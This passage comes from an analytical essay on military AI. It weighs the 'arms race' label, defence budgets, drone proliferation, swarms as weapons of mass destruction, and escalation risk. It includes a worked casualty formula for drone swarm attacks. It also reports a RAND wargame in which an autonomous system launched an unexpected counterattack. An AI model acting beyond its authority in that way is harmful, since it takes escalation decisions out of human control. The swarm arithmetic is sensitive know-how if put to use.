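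The Pentagon gives mixed reasons for its build-up. Pete Hegseth's January 2026 order describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", according to Lawfare. But when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command that September, he said the main lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to revise equipment together, as Ukrainians do. An army could want that without any rival to race, so in Richardson's terms much of this belongs to g.

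The command is also still a plan. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command needs legislation from Congress, although according to the memo Hegseth could delegate some existing powers to it if Congress does not act. Myers (2026) points out in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that its start-up money was to come from a bill that may never pass.

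### The money

Journalists often quote a Pentagon request of more than $13 billion for autonomous systems. That figure comes from the fiscal 2026 budget, the first to give autonomy its own section. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* puts the amount at $13.4 billion. The fiscal 2027 request, published in April 2026, is far larger.

| Budget | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of the defence budget or request |
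|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020, outside estimate | AI research and development | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| Fiscal 2026 request | Autonomy and autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | a little over 1% |
| Fiscal 2027 request | Uncrewed systems under one Pentagon office | about $54 billion | 3.6% |
| Fiscal 2027 request | All drones and defences against drones | about $75 billion | 5% |

The office in the third row is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million in the current year. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says the proposed increase appears to be the largest in a single year for any defence programme or office. The increase is roughly 240-fold, but most of it reflects a change in accounting. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings all uncrewed programmes together for the first time.

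The newer figure of $54 billion covers more than the earlier $13.4 billion, so it would be wrong to say that spending on autonomy is set to quadruple. Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026) lists training for drone operators, a supply network and protection for military bases among its uses. Much of the money would buy aircraft and logistics, and very little of it can be identified as spending on AI. The real increase is probably large, but the published figures are not enough to calculate it.

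Wallace's test concerns military spending as a whole. The Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion for 2027, 42 per cent more than in 2026, and growth on that scale would be far above his 10 per cent threshold. But $350 billion of the request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Without that money, the request would be about 9 per cent larger than the 2026 budget, and less after inflation. That is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold.

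Congress looks unlikely to approve the $350 billion. *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that House Republicans offered $60 billion for defence in July and that the Senate did not vote on a version before the November elections, in which the Democrats won control of Congress. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full package is "not going to happen", according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026). He thought a smaller bill might cover the budget shortfall from operations in Venezuela and Iran, but that money would refill stocks after a war rather than fund a race with China.

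Senators have tried to save part of the package by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the regular budget, with drones among the priorities, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The committee calls its bill the largest of its kind in American history, adjusted for inflation. Defence spending under the bill would still be only 3.22 per cent of national income, which the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes as substantially less than the Cold War average.

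A test based on total spending can miss a race in one kind of weapon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that if the extra money did not arrive, the department would consider how many of its most sophisticated weapons to "sacrifice in place of low-cost autonomous weapons" (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). If it made that trade, the number of autonomous weapons could grow very quickly while total spending hardly changed.

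The Chinese side of the test is even less certain. China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation, but it does not show how much went to AI. Some researchers told The New York Times that China spends about as much on military AI as the United States. The American total is also unknown, because some of the budgets are classified and the published spending is spread across many programmes. Production figures are no better a guide. Ferguson contrasts the 8 to 15 million drones that Chinese companies will make in 2026 with an American plan for 300,000 military drones by 2027, but Chinese companies make most of the world's civilian drones, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

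### The case against the term

Scharre argues that military AI spending is too small for the contest to count as an arms race. In 2021 he accepted that the United States and China have comparable forces and closely linked defence policies, as Wallace's definition requires, but said that AI research took up only 0.7 per cent of the American defence budget. Including private investment would raise the figure, but he argued that this would make the contest even less of an arms race, because most of that money has nothing to do with weapons. In 2025 he told Rodriguez that AI's share was still roughly 1 per cent. He prefers to call the contest an "adoption competition", in which the winner is the army that learns to use AI best.

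A small share does not quite prove Scharre's point, since Wallace's test measures growth, and a small budget can grow very fast. But he is right that AI spending could not have pushed up defence spending as a whole. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI research in 2020, total spending would have risen by 0.7 per cent. For comparison, Stephen Schwartz and colleagues estimated in *Atomic Audit* (1998) that nuclear weapons took up 29 per cent of American military spending between 1940 and 1996. Even the $75 billion request for drones, most of which is not for AI, comes to only 5 per cent.

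Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of military technology, wrote in a 2019 essay that the phrase "arms race" "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre builds on her point, noting that AI is not a weapon like a missile or a tank. In the nuclear arms race, analysts could count warheads and say who had more. But "AI" covers translation software as well as targeting software, so two people who say that China is ahead may be talking about different things. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, similarly says there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that a writer can choose a set to support almost any story.

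Michael Horowitz compares AI to electricity. If AI is a general-purpose technology, its effect on armies will be gradual and will reach everything they do. Scharre agrees, and thinks the greatest advantages may come from civilian uses. He notes that income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia, which industrialised late, and that these differences in growth led to differences in military power.

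This is a good reason not to describe competition in AI as an arms race, but it is weaker when applied to AI weapons. Horowitz also compared AI to the aeroplane when talking to The New York Times, but Britain and Germany raced to build military aircraft in the 1930s even though aviation had many peaceful uses. Hatz found the same distinction in the research she reviewed. Scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, but accept that this competition could include an arms race in military uses.

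### Racing to skip the tests

A country can also race by fielding weapons before it has finished testing them, which may even save money. Scharre, who rejects the idea of an AI arms race, thinks this danger is real. Software that learns from data can fail in ways its makers did not foresee, and an army finds those failures by testing in realistic conditions. If a rival seems about to field its own system, the army becomes more reluctant to spend months on testing.

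Secrecy can make this worse, because a government that can't see its rival's programme may well assume the worst. Jack Shanahan, the general who led Project Maven, described an "escalatory spiral" to The New York Times. It works like Richardson's, except that each country responds to what it imagines the other has.

Armies have strong reasons to want weapons that work, but they cut corners even without a rival. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Competition with China would add to existing pressures.

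Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, as Hatz summarises it, gives a reason to worry most about closely matched rivals. A country two years ahead can spend a year on testing and still finish first, but a country one month ahead cannot. The United States and China are probably close in military AI, though nobody outside their governments can be sure.

A made-up example illustrates the finding that safety work can increase the danger. Suppose a new system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and two countries both think that too dangerous to field. Engineers then cut the chance to 10 per cent, and both countries decide to go ahead. The chance of at least one disaster, if the two are independent, has risen from zero to 19 per cent. The engineers did useful work, but the governments used all of the benefit to move faster. This is a reason to agree on when a system is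 safe enough to use, as well as to fund safety research.

Scharre also accepts the term in a sense borrowed from biology, in which predators and prey both evolve to be faster and neither gains an advantage. Armies that automate to keep up with one another could end up in a similar race for speed, and people could struggle to control the wars that result. This race would not show up in military budgets, because a commander can switch a weapon to automatic without spending anything.

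### Whether the phrase fulfils itself

If governments believe they are in a race, they may start one. In a 2019 article excerpted by CNAS (2019), the think tank where he works, Scharre warned that the real danger was "the perception of a race", because it would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems. He later advised officials to stop talking about an AI arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that a country racing toward artificial general intelligence may convince its rivals that they have to race too.

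There is a nuclear precedent. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers ready to fire at the United States. The Americans built a thousand Minuteman missiles during the 1960s anyway, and the Soviet Union eventually built even more. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”* draws on this kind of history to warn against what Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up that doesn't suit the actual threat to a country.

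Whether talk of an arms race can start one depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, both countries build weapons regardless of what they believe about each other, so the phrase "arms race" makes no difference. In the stag hunt, the phrase could lead a government to build, because it might persuade that government that the chance of its rival holding back has fallen below two thirds.

The record since 2021 fits neither case perfectly. That year an American commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned about China's progress and urged the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats this as part of a campaign by the technology industry. But the same commission also asked for much better testing and international standards, so officials can evidently take a rival seriously without urging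 haste. China had already flown 67 drones in unison at an air show in 2016, and drones displayed in Beijing alarmed the Pentagon in 2025. American officials would have reacted to those drones whatever the competition was called.

Calling the competition an arms race probably affects how much risk officials will accept. Scharre concedes that people who want a slow bureaucracy to adopt AI have little reason to dwell on the technology's faults. Hegseth went much further in his January order. He called military AI a race and stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Lawfare. Imperfect alignment here means that an AI system may do something its users did not intend. Chinese planners can also read that sentence, which gives them reason to expect American weapons sooner and to spend less time testing their own.

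## How AI weapons differ from nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are few, costly and enormously destructive, while most AI weapons are cheap and numerous, and each does little damage by itself. AI weapons are therefore unlikely to deter a great power by threatening it with ruin, and their spread is much harder to prevent.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from one weapon | Up to a whole city | Usually a vehicle, a building or a few people |
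| Scarcest ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Combat data and skilled engineers |
| Visibility | Large plants, silos and test explosions | Visible factories, but invisible software |
| Makers | Governments and their contractors | Companies and volunteers as well as governments |
| Civilian uses | Few, mainly power and medicine | Almost every industry |
| Use in war | Twice, in 1945 | Every day |

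### Damage, materials and factories

A typical attack drone destroys one target, while a single nuclear bomb killed at least 90,000 people at Hiroshima. Poison gas killed about as many in the whole of the First World War, according to Kallenborn's *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for the US Air Force. A $400 Ukrainian drone destroyed a $19 million Russian helicopter (Chiu, *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, 2026), but no government would end a war over one helicopter. A country can also use such drones without expecting to lose its own cities in return, so the fear that restrains nuclear powers hardly applies.

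The parts of an autonomous drone are sold commercially. Ukrainian investigators who took apart Russian Molniya attack drones in 2026 found Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each (Meduza, *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer*, 2026). The computer is not on sale in Russia, but buyers can find it on resale markets (Semafor, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, 2026). The Molniya began as a "garage" project by civilian engineers and volunteers. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) finds that the Russian state tends to back such projects only after they have worked in battle.

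Footage from real combat, which engineers use to train recognition software, is much harder to buy than a computer. In May 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said foreign partners could train their AI models on Ukraine's battlefield data, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Countries that have recently fought a war, or whose partners have, therefore have an advantage. But footage is harder to control than uranium, because anyone who has footage can copy it.

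Satellites can photograph a drone factory, but not the software inside the drones. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that Anduril's Altius and the Bumblebee, a drone from a company that Eric Schmidt founded, can both work with or without a pilot. Kallenborn writes in an article for the Modern War Institute that full autonomy "exists primarily in code". If a treaty capped autonomous weapons, inspectors would therefore have to count something they can't see from outside.

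### Companies, civilian uses and daily combat

Governments closely guard nuclear weapons, as McNamara writes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024). Private contractors helped to build the American arsenal, but the government owned the warheads and was the only customer. Palantir, by contrast, supplies software to the armed forces of the United States, Britain and Ukraine, among others. Such a company can spread a military capability to several countries, which no nuclear laboratory was free to do. It can also refuse a customer's terms. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk, partly because the company wanted to limit the use of its technology in automated weapons, The New York Times reported. Nuclear treaties bind states, so rules modelled on them would not cover much of this activity unless governments also regulated the companies.

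AI's civilian uses make it harder to build a taboo against AI weapons. McNamara credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with helping to make it shameful to acquire nuclear weapons, but few people will be horrified by a technology that is also used to read medical scans. He suggests starting with norms for narrower military uses, such as autonomous weapons and targeted killing, though in 2024 he thought even those norms were unlikely.

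Weapons become autonomous gradually, and no step is as obvious as the first use of a nuclear weapon would be. Drones already make about 95 per cent of battlefield strikes in Ukraine, according to Fedorov, quoted in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). Most of these drones have human pilots, but software first helps a drone to navigate, then keeps it locked on a target that the pilot has picked, and eventually picks the target. People who want limits are therefore asking armies to restrain a technology that soldiers already depend on and that engineers improve every week.

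### "The Kalashnikovs of tomorrow"

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) likened autonomous weapons to the Kalashnikov and predicted that once armies mass-produced them, they would reach the black market, terrorists, dictators and warlords. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, told Business Insider that he was thinking of civil wars and of governments that use Kalashnikovs to oppress their own people. The letter excluded drones for which people make all the targeting decisions, which are the drones that have since spread most.

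President Zelensky said in July that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The current output is about 27,000 a day, above Ferguson's estimate of 10,000 to 20,000. Most of the drones are small FPV drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles. РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* puts this year's FPV output at 8 to 9 million. Ukraine makes only about 300 long-range drones a day but plans to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

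The growth figure in the headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, measures deliveries to one state agency, not production. Those deliveries were almost 3.7 times as large as in the same period of 2025, so they rose by about 270 per cent, not 370.

Russia is expanding too. Zelensky said that internal Russian documents show plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and on loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). Turkey has done more than either country to spread larger armed drones. It has sold its Bayraktar TB2, which a crew flies by remote control, to more than 30 countries. Kallenborn cites a count of 95 countries with military drones of some kind by about 2020. Armed groups have them as well. Islamic State carried out more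 than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul.

Drones that choose their own targets are much harder to count, because neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes a figure. Meduza reports that, as of August 2026, both had used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator had picked the target. The best-documented exception is a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, which killed three civilians at a petrol station. The drone that killed them flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras but no antennas in the wreckage of such drones. They believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software searched for propane tanks. The drone missed the tanks and exploded nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian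 deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

This account comes largely from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. But New York Times reporters saw two similar wrecks and photographed the computer inside each. The officials say Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the attack, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) reported a claim that Russia was already using them there on a mass scale.

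Other cases are less certain. Bondar adds that Russia's self-targeting V2U drones seem to coordinate using visual markings. Fedorov has said Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers around mid-2024. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, without a link to an operator. The drone's manufacturer replied that a person always chooses the target.

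These reports suggest that drones which choose their own targets are used repeatedly in combat but are still a very small share of the total. Even 10,000 of them would be only a tenth of one per cent of Ukraine's yearly output. One reason is that armies have another way to avoid jamming, which is to use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable carries no radio signal to jam and leaves the pilot in control. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these make up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20 per cent.

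The 2015 letter was therefore right about price and mass production, but so far mainly for piloted drones, which it left out. Its comparison with the Kalashnikov may also mislead, because a rifle from the 1960s still works today, whereas recognition software can fail once the enemy changes its camouflage or decoys. A warlord who buys autonomous drones may also need engineers to keep them useful. That could slow the spread of these weapons, although a group that wants to attack unprotected civilians would need to update the software much less.

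### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones use facial recognition to hunt people. A fictional manufacturer boasts that $25 million worth of them could wipe out half a city. The film dramatises an argument that can be set out in five steps:

1. A small drone with a small explosive charge can kill a person.
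2. A drone that finds and attacks people by itself needs no pilot.
3. The size of an attack therefore depends on how many drones the attackers can buy, and no longer on how many people will take part.
4. A small group with enough money could kill thousands.
5. A weapon that lets a few people kill thousands is a weapon of mass destruction.

The third step distinguishes the drones from rifles. A million rifles could also kill a million people, but only if a great many soldiers agreed to fire them.

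Kallenborn reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. He defines a swarm as a group of drones that share a goal and adjust their behaviour by communicating with one another. A swarm can be made large enough to pass any threshold for mass casualties. People can't direct thousands of drones at once, so a very large swarm would have to choose its own targets. He argued in 2020 that software could not reliably tell fighters from civilians. Such a swarm would therefore have two of the features that distinguish weapons of mass destruction: enormous harm and an inability to spare civilians. He accepts that it lacks a third, an unusual way of killing such as disease or radiation.

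Kallenborn's argument is more vulnerable to technical progress. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2020, so his example of software that mistakes a rake for a rifle is now less convincing. It is still hard to tell whether a man with a rifle is a soldier or a farmer, but better software would weaken the claim that swarms are indiscriminate by nature. It would also strengthen Russell's argument, because a government could use drones that recognise people accurately to kill a particular group. Kallenborn shares this fear and notes that ethnic differences are often visible.

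### How harm grows with numbers

A simple formula gives the number of deaths to expect from a swarm:

deaths = N × (1 − L) × h × k

Here N is the number of drones launched, L is the share that defences stop, h is the share of the remaining drones that hit someone, and k is the number of people each hit kills. Suppose half of the drones that get through hit someone and each hit kills one person. Both numbers are guesses, and the hit rate would fall once people went indoors. The figure for L is 55 per cent, the share of Russia's jet-powered drones that Ukraine was shooting down in September 2026, according to Zoria. Those drones are larger and faster than the ones in Russell's film, so it is only a rough guide.

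| Share stopped by defences | Deaths from 10,000 drones | Drones needed to kill 90,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 180,000 |
| 55% | 2,250 | 400,000 |
| 95% | 250 | 3.6 million |

Ukraine makes 400,000 drones in about 15 days. At $800 each, enough for a $400 drone and a computer, they would cost $320 million. In theory, a large industrial country could build enough drones to kill as many people as the Hiroshima bomb did.

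The formula treats losses as a fixed share, but defences can also run out of ammunition or time. Suppose a city can stop at most 5,500 drones. If the enemy launches 10,000, 4,500 get through and 2,250 people die. If it launches 20,000, 14,500 get through and 7,250 people die, so twice as many drones kill more than three times as many people. Kallenborn cites a model of an attack on an American destroyer in which eight drones overwhelmed the ship's defences and scored about four hits. Jamming reduced the number of hits considerably.

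The arithmetic leaves out most of what makes such an attack difficult. Small drones have short ranges, so someone has to bring them close to the city, charge them, arm them and launch them. If one person could prepare 100 drones in a day, preparing 400,000 in a day would take 4,000 people, which undermines the idea that a small group could carry out the attack. Wind, rain and snow can also keep small drones from flying. In a later chapter, *Swarming Drones*, Kallenborn adds that sustaining swarms requires a strong industrial base.

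People can also defend themselves against drones in ways that would be useless against a nuclear explosion. Kallenborn cites an inventory of 537 anti-drone systems on the market, and the options range from jammers and microwave weapons to nets. Jamming the link to a pilot doesn't stop an autonomous drone, but a swarm still depends on links between its drones. Drones that run the same software may also share the same weakness, so one good decoy could fool thousands of them.

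A single nuclear weapon flattens buildings, starts fires and can spread radioactive fallout, while even a successful swarm of small anti-personnel drones would leave most of a city standing. Kallenborn himself thinks swarms are unlikely to match most major nuclear weapons. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, which presents a talk he gave, likens them to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and potentially the smallest nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons are probably the closest match, since they too are deadliest against people without protection. A large swarm can therefore fairly be called a "weapon of mass destruction" without being comparable to a nuclear arsenal.

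### Why hidden software deters badly

Nuclear weapons deter because the damage they cause is known from Hiroshima and later tests, and is nearly impossible to avoid. If defences stopped 95 per cent of an attack by 1,000 warheads, 50 would still arrive, enough to destroy a country's largest cities. If they stopped 95 per cent of 10,000 small drones, the attack in the table would kill 250 people. That would be an atrocity, but it might not stop a great power from going to war. Kallenborn concludes that swarms would make poor strategic deterrents because an enemy will believe a threat only if it is reliable.

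A government would also struggle to prove what its software can do. A thousand drones formed moving pictures of the Olympic rings for the 2018 Winter Games, but a spectator could not tell whether they were coordinating or following a script. Such a display could therefore help a weak country bluff, and it might not convince anyone of a strong country's abilities.

If a government demonstrates how its drones find their targets, the enemy can prepare decoys or jam the links between the drones. A nuclear test also reveals information, but nothing that would let a city survive the bomb. The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long argued in 2020 that states gain most from revealing a secret capability when a rival can't easily counter it. Software is often easy to counter once a rival understands it, so governments have a reason to keep their best systems secret, even though secret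 systems don't deter anyone.

A country can show results without showing its methods, for example by sinking a target ship in an exercise. Success in war is even more convincing, and Ukraine's record probably makes other governments think harder about invading a country with many drones. But that success proves only that the drones worked against the defences of the time, and using weapons in war also reveals secrets. The Russian computer recovered in Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts were able to view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and read the code that showed which targets it would attack.

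## Whether AI weapons make escalation more likely

A weapon can make a crisis more dangerous even if it is a poor deterrent. AI could plausibly do this in several ways, but the evidence is limited. Most of it comes from simulated crises, and the results depend heavily on how researchers design them.

Escalation means a move to a wider or more violent conflict. Governments sometimes escalate deliberately, but most worries about AI are about escalation that nobody wants. Such escalation is accidental if a weapon fires when nobody meant it to, and inadvertent if a government deliberately takes a step without realising how seriously its rival will take it.

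### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how two sides could start a war that neither wants. He imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, and each knows the other may be thinking the same, so either might shoot first in self-defence. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

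That fear becomes dangerous when a country expects to lose less by striking first than by waiting. Suppose it would lose 100 units of whatever it values if its rival struck first, but less if it struck first itself, because it would destroy some of the rival's weapons. If it waits and the rival attacks with probability p, it expects to lose 100p. A government that cares only about its own losses should therefore strike first if p is greater than its loss from striking first divided by 100.

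| Rival's weapons that survive a first strike | Loss after striking first | Strike first if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 95 | 95% |
| About half | 60 | 60% |
| Very few | 20 | 20% |

Two countries with well-hidden missiles are in the top row, and only an extremely convincing alarm would give either a reason to attack. In the bottom row, a weak alarm may be enough. Suppose each country puts the chance of attack at 15 per cent, then one sees bombers moving and raises its estimate to 25. It now has a reason to strike. Its rival can work this out, which gives the rival a reason to strike even sooner. Crisis stability depends on keeping both countries near the top of the table, where neither gains by striking first.

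Real leaders have been more cautious than this calculation implies. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in the 1950s and never attacked. The calculation leaves out leaders' horror at starting a nuclear war and their hope that a crisis will pass. But it shows where AI could do harm. Software that finds hidden missiles would lower the loss from striking first, while fast automated weapons could make an attack seem more likely and leave less time to check whether one is really coming.

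### Machines reacting to machines

Consider two rival navies patrolling the same stretch of water:

1. Each navy sets its defences to fire automatically, as crews can with Phalanx.
2. A drone from one navy strays too close to a ship from the other, and the ship's system shoots it down.
3. The first navy's software classifies the shot as an attack and fires at the ship.
4. By the time the commanders understand what has happened, sailors are dead and each government has evidence that the other fired on its forces.

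The danger comes from how the two navies' settings interact, even if each navy's settings are sensible on their own. Neither navy can test that interaction in advance because it doesn't have the other's software.

Writers on the subject call the extreme version a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. American regulators traced the crash to a large investor's program for selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program worked as designed, selling faster when trading volume rose, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. The Dow Jones index was down by about 9 per cent at its lowest point that afternoon, but recovered most of the loss within minutes.

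The comparison leaves out how the crash ended. The futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, buyers returned and prices began to rise. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. In a battle, nobody has the authority to pause both sides, and deaths cannot be reversed. The closest proposal, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" under which states would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. That could help governments recognise an accident afterwards, but it would not stop one in progress.

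In other respects, automated systems are less likely to escalate out of control in war than in the stock market. Investors had allowed their programs to trade repeatedly, but a ship's automatic gun has narrower authority and can't order an air strike on a port. Ships also run out of missiles, and drones need minutes or hours to reach distant targets. Unless governments also automate the decision to widen a war, people will decide what to do after the first exchange of fire, though they may be angry and badly informed. The flash crash is therefore a better guide to how a skirmish could start than to how a full war could.

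A 2020 wargame supports this more limited fear. It is described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation that works with the military. In one scenario, North Korea launched a missile and a system operated by the United States and Japan responded by itself with an unexpected counterattack, according to The New York Times. The researchers concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to signal resolve. This is worrying because a player who switches weapons to automatic to look determined gives up some of the chance to stop them. However, this was a single exploratory game, so it can show how such an accident might happen but not how often.

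*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that nobody had properly tested the claims about flash wars. CSIS ran its own games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised a fictional nuclear power whose rival was threatening one of its allies. The researchers randomly split them into two groups and told only one how advanced the rival's military AI was. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The players didn't know that the rival's moves followed a script that became steadily more aggressive.

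The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, and nobody relied on military force alone. This is useful evidence that a rival's AI does not by itself panic experienced officials. But with about 15 people in each group, even if 30 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other made a given choice, a standard test would miss the difference more than a third of the time. The experiment also varied only what players knew about the rival's AI. No automated weapon fired at anyone, so the result has little bearing on the accident in RAND's game.

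### Finding an opponent's nuclear forces

Submarines and mobile launchers preserve a country's ability to retaliate because they are hard to find. AI could help find them by searching more sensor data than human analysts can. The Modern War Institute describes systems that might detect a submarine's wake or the tiny changes it causes in water temperature. Other systems might track missile launchers on roads and railways almost continuously. Chinese analysts have suggested using large groups of underwater drones to follow American missile submarines through narrow passages.

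To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to find almost all of its enemy's missile submarines, because a single surviving American one could carry 20 missiles, most with several warheads. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If the country had only two at sea, the chance of sinking both would be 81 per cent. A new sensor that revealed one submarine might also reveal the rest, in which case the searches would not be independent and a large fleet would offer much less protection.

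AI can also help the side that is hiding. Underwater drones could imitate the signals of a missile submarine, and software could insert false images into an enemy's satellite feed. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" and so allow nuclear deterrence to hold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon also expects countermeasures to work, even against superintelligent AI.

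If Geist and Fearon are right, a disarming attack will remain a terrible gamble. But a government that can't be sure its submarines are still hidden may fear one anyway. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that a group of experts convened by RAND thought better intelligence analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable and push them into drastic steps. Rendall and his co-authors add that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to launch their weapons. In the calculation above, a government acts on the losses it expects, which may differ greatly from the losses it would suffer.

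This danger is probably greatest for countries with small arsenals. South Korea already plans to destroy North Korean missiles with conventional weapons if it has to. If AI made that plan more likely to work, a possibility the Modern War Institute raises, North Korea would have more reason in a crisis to fire early or to set its missiles to launch automatically.

A conventional war could create the same fear even without new sensors. Military AI depends on data from satellites and radars, so an enemy has reason to attack them, but some are also used to detect nuclear attacks. CSIS warns that a state trying to cripple its enemy's algorithms might leave the enemy unable to detect an attack and set off an automatic nuclear response. In the last round of CSIS's game, the scripted rival attacked early-warning radars and intelligence satellites with conventional weapons.

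### When no soldiers are at risk

Critics of autonomous weapons fear that leaders will start more fights if they can send drones instead of pilots, because they would be risking mainly money rather than deaths they may have to explain to voters. But leaders also have less reason to retaliate when they lose a drone instead of a pilot, and some evidence supports this.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said that having someone on board would have made "a big, big difference". He called off a retaliatory strike at short notice, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. In wargames that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg published in 2022, players also retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

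The same incident also supports the critics. An Iranian commander said his forces could have shot down a crewed American plane flying nearby, but chose not to. If he was telling the truth, Iran shot down the drone partly because it had no crew. Drones may therefore cause more incidents while making each one less dangerous. Suppose crewed aircraft would lead to two clashes, each with a 4 per cent chance of starting a war. The chance of at least one war would be about 8 per cent. If drones led to ten clashes, each with a 1 per cent chance, the total would be nearly 10 per cent, but with only five clashes it would be about 5 per cent. Nobody has good enough data to say which case is closer to the truth.

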